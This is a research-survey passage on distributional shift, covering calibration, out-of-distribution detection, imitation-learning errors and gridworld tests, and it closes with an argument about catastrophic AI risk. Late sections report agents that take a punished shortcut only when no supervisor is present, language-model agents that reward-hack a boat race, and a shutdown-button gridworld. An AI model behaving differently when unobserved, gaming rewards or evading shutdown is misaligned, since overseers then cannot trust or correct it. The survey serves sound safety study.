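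Even with the best method, a model can make many confident errors. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then mixed DNA from 60 other classes into the test data. Of the predictions an ensemble made with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were right.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and confirmed that calibration worsens under shift. In some newer families, including vision transformers, calibration worsened so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more in practice. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated under shift.

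Ovadia and colleagues had found that the correction method with the best calibration on ordinary data was often not the best under shift. Minderer and colleagues compared different kinds of network instead, and found that the best-calibrated kinds on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on several shifted datasets. Testing calibration on ordinary data therefore seems more useful for choosing a network than for choosing a correction method. More pretraining data did not consistently improve calibration. One network's expected calibration error was about 0.018 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

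Results on hospital records were less encouraging. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care without data from certain groups, such as patients with epilepsy or planned admissions, then tested whether the models were less certain about those groups. Almost every method, including ensembles, failed except on newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a model can be right about a new group whose records resemble everyone else's.

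In another test, the researchers multiplied one measurement in each record by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a data-entry error might. Most of the networks became more confident as the values became less plausible.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is a general property of ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

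As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, each logit has the form α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α, so the softmax confidence approaches 100% for almost every direction. For example, if the gap between two logits is α/2, confidence is 73% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 20. Temperature scaling only delays this, because it divides the gap by a constant.

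Hein and colleagues confirmed this with random noise images. Multiplying the typical noise image by only 1.5 was enough for a network trained on MNIST to reach 99.9% confidence, while a network trained on CIFAR-10 required a factor of 8.1. The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when the researchers forced the multiplied images back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98% of them.

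Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the share of overconfident predictions in the same test from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also helped the network recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, but barely helped with CIFAR-100, whose everyday photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class to the network and proves that the network favours this class for inputs far from the training data. The proof does not cover unfamiliar inputs close to the training data.

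### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how familiar each input is and sets aside those that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the model's confidence in its top answer. Developers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, then measure what share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepts.

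Softmax discards information that could help. It depends only on the differences between logits, so (12, 2, 2) and (4, −6, −6) both give a confidence of 99.99%. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_i)

The first input has an energy of about −12 and the second about −4. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so a detector treats high energy as a warning. In a real case, a network trained on CIFAR-10 was almost equally confident about one of its own test images (1.0) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

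Averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score cut the share of wrongly accepted images from 51% to 33%. AUROC improved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and fell on two of the six datasets. Fine-tuning the network on a large collection of other images cut wrong acceptances to 3%, but this depends on having examples that prepare the network for what it will meet. The energy score can also fail on inputs far from the training data, because the largest logit may grow along with the gaps between logits that Hein and colleagues studied.

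### Why a model of the data is not a reliable detector

A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns how likely each possible input is, and to reject unlikely inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and all of them gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than the training images. Averaging five models made almost no difference.

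The house-number images get higher likelihoods because their pixel values have about the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less. In a simple model with 1,000 independent Gaussian pixel values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, an image's log-likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 1,000 for a typical training image and about 500 for a typical image from a set with the same mean but variance 0.5. The lower-variance image's log-likelihood is therefore about 250 higher, even though the training data would almost never contain an image with so little contrast. Nalisnick and colleagues raised the likelihood of real images in the same way, by making them greyer.

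Likelihood is still useful in some settings. In the study of hospital records, the simple density models were among the few that detected the multiplied measurements, and they were the best at telling one hospital database from another.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the difficulty is more basic than the choice of score. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs. If an aeroplane happens to have the features of one of them, the classifier gives a confident answer. Conversely, an ordinary photograph that contains two ImageNet objects produces uncertainty even though it resembles the training data.

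The same argument applies to ensembles. With enough training data, the networks in an ensemble stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. For generative models, the relevant quantity is the ratio of an input's likelihood under the new source to its likelihood under the old one, and a model of the old source gives only the latter. No such method can therefore work for every shift, but a detector may still be useful for a particular one, and benchmark results vary enormously.

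### A 2026 benchmark

Researchers often distinguish far-OOD inputs, which look very different from the training data, from near-OOD inputs, which resemble it. The widely used OpenOOD benchmark reports results for the two separately, as Genç and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an especially hard near-OOD test from 655 images in ImageNet's validation set. The original annotators had given each image one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, but closer inspection showed that none of the labels fitted. For example, a picture of a fish called a Denison barb had the label "electric ray".

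The researchers tried 21 detectors on eight networks. The most accurate network, paired with the best detector for each dataset, wrongly accepted 1.2% of images in a set of plants, 16.9% in NINCO, an earlier benchmark of carefully checked images, and 65.0% in the new benchmark. No network did better than 64.4% on the new images. These figures somewhat understate the error rates, because the researchers picked the best detector after seeing the results. But the new images had already misled human annotators, so most deployments should be easier.

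Models that match images to text did better when the researchers supplied names of things outside the 1,000 classes. When a language model suggested names closely related to each class, the best of them wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar objects. With the objects' correct names, the figure fell to 6%. The models could distinguish the objects, but the detector had to be given the right things to look for, which is close to the point Li and colleagues make.

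Even a good detector produces many false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images flags 495 of them by mistake. At the NINCO rate, it also catches 83 of the unfamiliar ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. At the rate for the new benchmark, it catches 35, and about one flag in fifteen is correct. A deployer should estimate this workload before relying on people to review the flags.

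### Using the score

The most direct use of a confidence score is to decide which cases to refer to a person. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the system should refer any case in which its chance of being right is below 90%. This rule fails if shift has made the model overconfident. If the model is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 95%, the system will keep those cases even though their errors cost, on average, twice as much as reviewing them would.

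Accuracy matters as well as calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate network with a slightly better-calibrated one from the same family. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty for errors and referrals, as long as the system referred no more than 70% of cases.

Confidence can also help estimate accuracy without labels. If a model were perfectly calibrated in the new setting, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, but shift tends to make that estimate too high. Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead. If a model is 90% accurate on held-out data, they find the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. If only 78% of the new inputs exceed it, they estimate the new accuracy at 78%. This assumes that confidence falls in step with accuracy. Like any method without labels, it also cannot detect when the correct answers for the same inputs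 have changed.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and computes an error score for each, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a 90% rate with 1,000 examples, the cutoff is the 901st smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. The 90% guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets will be large.

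The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new case and the labelled examples is equally likely. Shift breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, groups A and B made up 90% and 10% of the old data and half each of the new. If the sets include the right answer for 93% of A and 63% of B, they include it for 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90% of the old cases but only 78% of the new ones.

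Under covariate shift, the developer can correct this by weighting the labelled examples by importance when computing the cutoff, and including the new input's weight in the calculation. Errors on group B then count for more, so the cutoff rises and the sets grow until they again include the right answer 90% of the time overall. This correction has the usual limits of importance weighting, and it restores only the average, so the sets could still include the right answer for 98% of group A and 82% of group B.

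### Language models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, to measure how often language models decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

This rate does not measure accuracy, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. It also does not test distributional shift itself, because a model may lack a fact about a familiar subject, and it may answer confidently in an unfamiliar setting where its usual knowledge no longer applies.

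## Testing agents in unfamiliar situations, and the argument about catastrophic risk

An agent, such as a robot or a program that carries out a long task, affects its own future inputs, whereas a classifier that mislabels one X-ray does not change the next one. If a self-driving car trained on recordings of careful drivers drifts towards the kerb, its camera shows a view of the road that rarely appears in those recordings. The car's mistake has caused a distributional shift, although the roads have not changed.

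Suppose an agent has learned to imitate an expert and makes an error on 1% of steps in the situations the expert usually meets. If it recovers from each error at once, it makes one error on average in 100 steps. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is also wrong. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing this over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 errors.

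### Compounding errors and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. For a policy π, which is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, the bound is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is π*, and ε is the learner's error rate in situations the expert meets. T is squared because an error can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. In the example T²ε is 100, so the bound does not rule out an error at every step.

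More demonstrations may not help, because an expert who rarely makes mistakes rarely shows how to recover from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. The learner then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain on everything and repeat. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies:

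J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations gathered over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T.

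Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger gave the learner examples of how to get free. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner's earlier answers affected only a small part of each input. Accuracy on that task rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

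*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that, in the worst case, querying the expert is no better than plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can keep total error growing only in proportion to T. Their result requires a particular loss function (the logarithmic loss), an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that uses one policy throughout and could in principle match the expert exactly. Compounding errors are therefore not inevitable, though Foster and colleagues still expect DAgger-style training to help in practice.

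Language models can also become less accurate after making mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. The researchers edited the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a related finding that models do not recover after going wrong in a conversation. Both findings date from 2025, and today's models may do better.

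Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It trains an agent on a fixed record of past actions and rewards, and the agent may then choose actions that the record barely covers.

### Changes in the environment

The environment can change too. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five things that can differ: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how its hardware or software carries out the policy, how the environment responds to its actions, and how it earns rewards. They reserve the term "distributional shift" for these changes, which would exclude the drifting car. In the benchmarks and experiments they examined, no method did best under every kind of change. A developer who reports that an agent is robust should therefore say which changes it was robust to.

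One remedy is to vary the training environment. CoinRun, a platform game, and Procgen, a collection of games, generate new levels automatically, so researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others. Robot developers randomise the lighting or physics of their simulators to narrow the simulation-to-reality gap. The simulated robot benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that training a robot model on varied conditions raised its success rate on new tasks under such conditions from 47.9% to 70.1%. The model succeeded only 20.8% of the time when the camera's calibration changed, even though its training had included such changes.

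### Lava World

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of how agents handle a change they have not trained on. In Lava World, an agent on a grid has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. If it steps into the lava, it loses another 50 points and the attempt ends. After training the agent, the researchers moved the bridge up or down by one cell and tested the agent without further training.

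The researchers trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, which learn by trial and error from rewards, for a million steps each. In the test version, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. An agent that walks directly into the lava scores in the −50s, and one that is stuck for all 100 steps scores −100, so the averages suggest that getting stuck was a common failure. The researchers had discarded the worst quarter of training runs, which may have made the results look better than they were.

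Leike and colleagues describe two solutions. An agent can sense where the lava is and steer around it, or it can learn a route that stays as far from the lava as possible, so that a small change does no harm. The wide margin also protects the agent from changes that happen between one observation and the next. Ordinary training does little to encourage that margin, because in the training version the agent loses points for a detour and the lava never moves.

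Training the agent on many versions of Lava World would defeat the purpose of the test, because the test version would be another example of what it had trained on. Such training would still be a sensible way to prepare an agent that actually had to cross lava.

### The 2026 rerun with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to language models. The prompt showed the grid, identified the agent's symbol and listed the four possible moves, but did not mention a goal or rewards. These are the average scores in Lava World, where the maximum is about 40:

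| Model, without training on the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.93 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.12 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.54 |

A typical success scored about 40 and a typical fall into the lava about −55. If nearly every attempt ended in one of these two ways, the best model reached the goal about half the time and the worst almost never did.

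These scores do not measure distributional shift in the original sense. Rainbow and A2C had practised with the bridge in one place before the researchers moved it. The language models had not practised on either version, so they had to guess the goal, and there was no earlier performance to compare with. Some of their failures came from misreading the grid. In one attempt, GPT-5-mini miscounted the columns, concluded it was directly below a gap in the lava, and moved up into the lava. All four models are well behind the strongest ones available in December 2026.

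Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, that had scored between −52 and −60 on Lava World before training. Their scores rose steadily during training, and their scores on validation levels followed closely. This would be good evidence of robustness if the validation levels had the bridge in places that never appeared in training, but Çağatan and Zhao do not explain how they chose those levels. If the layouts were the same, the models only learned the task, and the experiment is the kind of training on variants that Leike and colleagues ruled out.

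### Why the problem could be catastrophic

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about what would happen if a much more capable system failed in an unfamiliar situation. Their argument has four premises:

1. Tests sample only some of the situations a system could meet.
2. Powerful systems will meet situations outside that sample.
3. Good behaviour in training does not settle how a system will behave there.
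4. In some of those situations, a single failure may be irreversible.

If all four are true, a system could pass every test and then do permanent harm. The argument establishes that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

A system can fail in an unfamiliar situation by losing its competence, as the agents in Lava World did when they ran into the lava, or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. For example, if a game always places a coin at the right-hand end of the level, an agent rewarded for collecting the coin may learn to run to the right instead. Its behaviour in training would look the same either way. If the developers then move the coin, that agent will still avoid every obstacle but run past the coin.

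A confused system can do great harm if it controls something dangerous, such as a power grid, but its confusion will often be obvious and may limit what it can do. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal could be harder to notice and stop, so the argument about catastrophic risk relies mainly on this kind of failure.

### How well the premises hold up

Leike and colleagues note that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. If a system handles 1,000 randomly chosen situations without failing, its developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. This bound applies only to situations drawn from the same source as the tests.

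Testing each change separately may not be enough. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that one robot model succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another, but only 12.5% when both occurred together. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the combination may have made most of the eight tasks nearly impossible. All five models in the comparison scored between 9% and 13% on it.

Even a broadly trained AI system can meet situations outside its tests, because developers cannot safely rehearse some of the situations that matter most. A model trained on a large share of the world's writing will encounter fewer unfamiliar situations than a robot trained in one factory, but developers still cannot give it real control of a power grid to find out whether it would misuse that control. They can simulate the grid, though a capable system may be able to tell the simulation from the real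 thing.

Leike and colleagues illustrated that problem with a gridworld in which a supervisor is present in half of the attempts and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. Two agents, Rainbow and A2C, learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. A developer who watched only the supervised attempts would have seen nothing wrong. But the agents had experienced both conditions in training and received more reward for taking the shortcut when nobody punished it. The result shows that rewards can teach an agent to behave differently when unsupervised, but not that an agent would do so without such a reward.

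Good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, partly because of underspecification: many different models can fit the same training data equally well. How often this leads to bad behaviour is an empirical question. An agent can also score well while misunderstanding its situation. In another gridworld, the agent's route passes over a tile that may shut it down, and a button elsewhere disables the shutdown. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone. Çağatan and Zhao found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible on this measure, but it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, so its score did not show what it would do if it understood that the tile could shut it down.

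*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports something similar with robots. Models that did well on the usual tasks made nearly the same movements when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text, and still made the original grasping movement after the researchers removed the object. So success on the usual tasks did not show that the models were following the instruction. The researchers caution that this does not prove the models had memorised their movements.

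Both examples come from simple simulated tasks. They support the premise, but neither shows a capable system pursuing a harmful goal in an unfamiliar situation.

Leike and colleagues argue that agents have an incentive to become robust, because an agent that copes better with change usually earns more reward. An agent has no such incentive, they say, to correct a faulty reward. They conclude that safety researchers should probably prioritize specifying the right objective over robustness.

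This is a good reason to expect lost competence to become less common as systems improve. But the incentive works only if training includes the relevant changes or the agent can anticipate them, and Rainbow and A2C failed in Lava World despite the heavy penalty for touching lava. The incentive also does little to correct wrong goals. An agent that has learned to run right earns full reward as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end of the level, and greater robustness would only make it better at running right in new levels.

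Experiments by Çağatan and Zhao illustrate how an agent can become more competent without its goal improving. In a boat race, the agent earned points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, although the designers wanted it to complete laps. After reinforcement learning, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth over one tile. They earned about 22 points, while their score for progress ended near 0 out of 50. A faulty reward caused this behavior, not a distributional shift, so the result supports the point about incentives but is not an example of a good goal failing in a new situation.

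Monitoring and correction are the main answer to the claim that one failure may be irreversible. Most failures do limited damage, and people can stop the system, repair it and retrain it. In DAgger, for example, an expert corrects the learner's mistakes after it has made them. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, simply pausing a robot after a disturbance raised average success rates by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five models, but lowered the fifth's by 16.

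People can correct a failure only if they notice it in time and can undo the damage. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs miss many cases that resemble the training data, and a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may not look unusual. If a mistake is permanent, the expert cannot get back on course. In that case, u is as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee loses its advantage. Developers would then have to prevent the first failure, because they could not learn from it.

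How much this should worry people depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If a system faced 1,000 high-stakes situations, each with an independent 0.1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. If the chance in each were 0.001%, the chance of at least one would be 1%. The failures might not be independent, because many copies of the same model could make the same mistake in the same unfamiliar situation. Switching off one copy would then be less likely to contain the damage.
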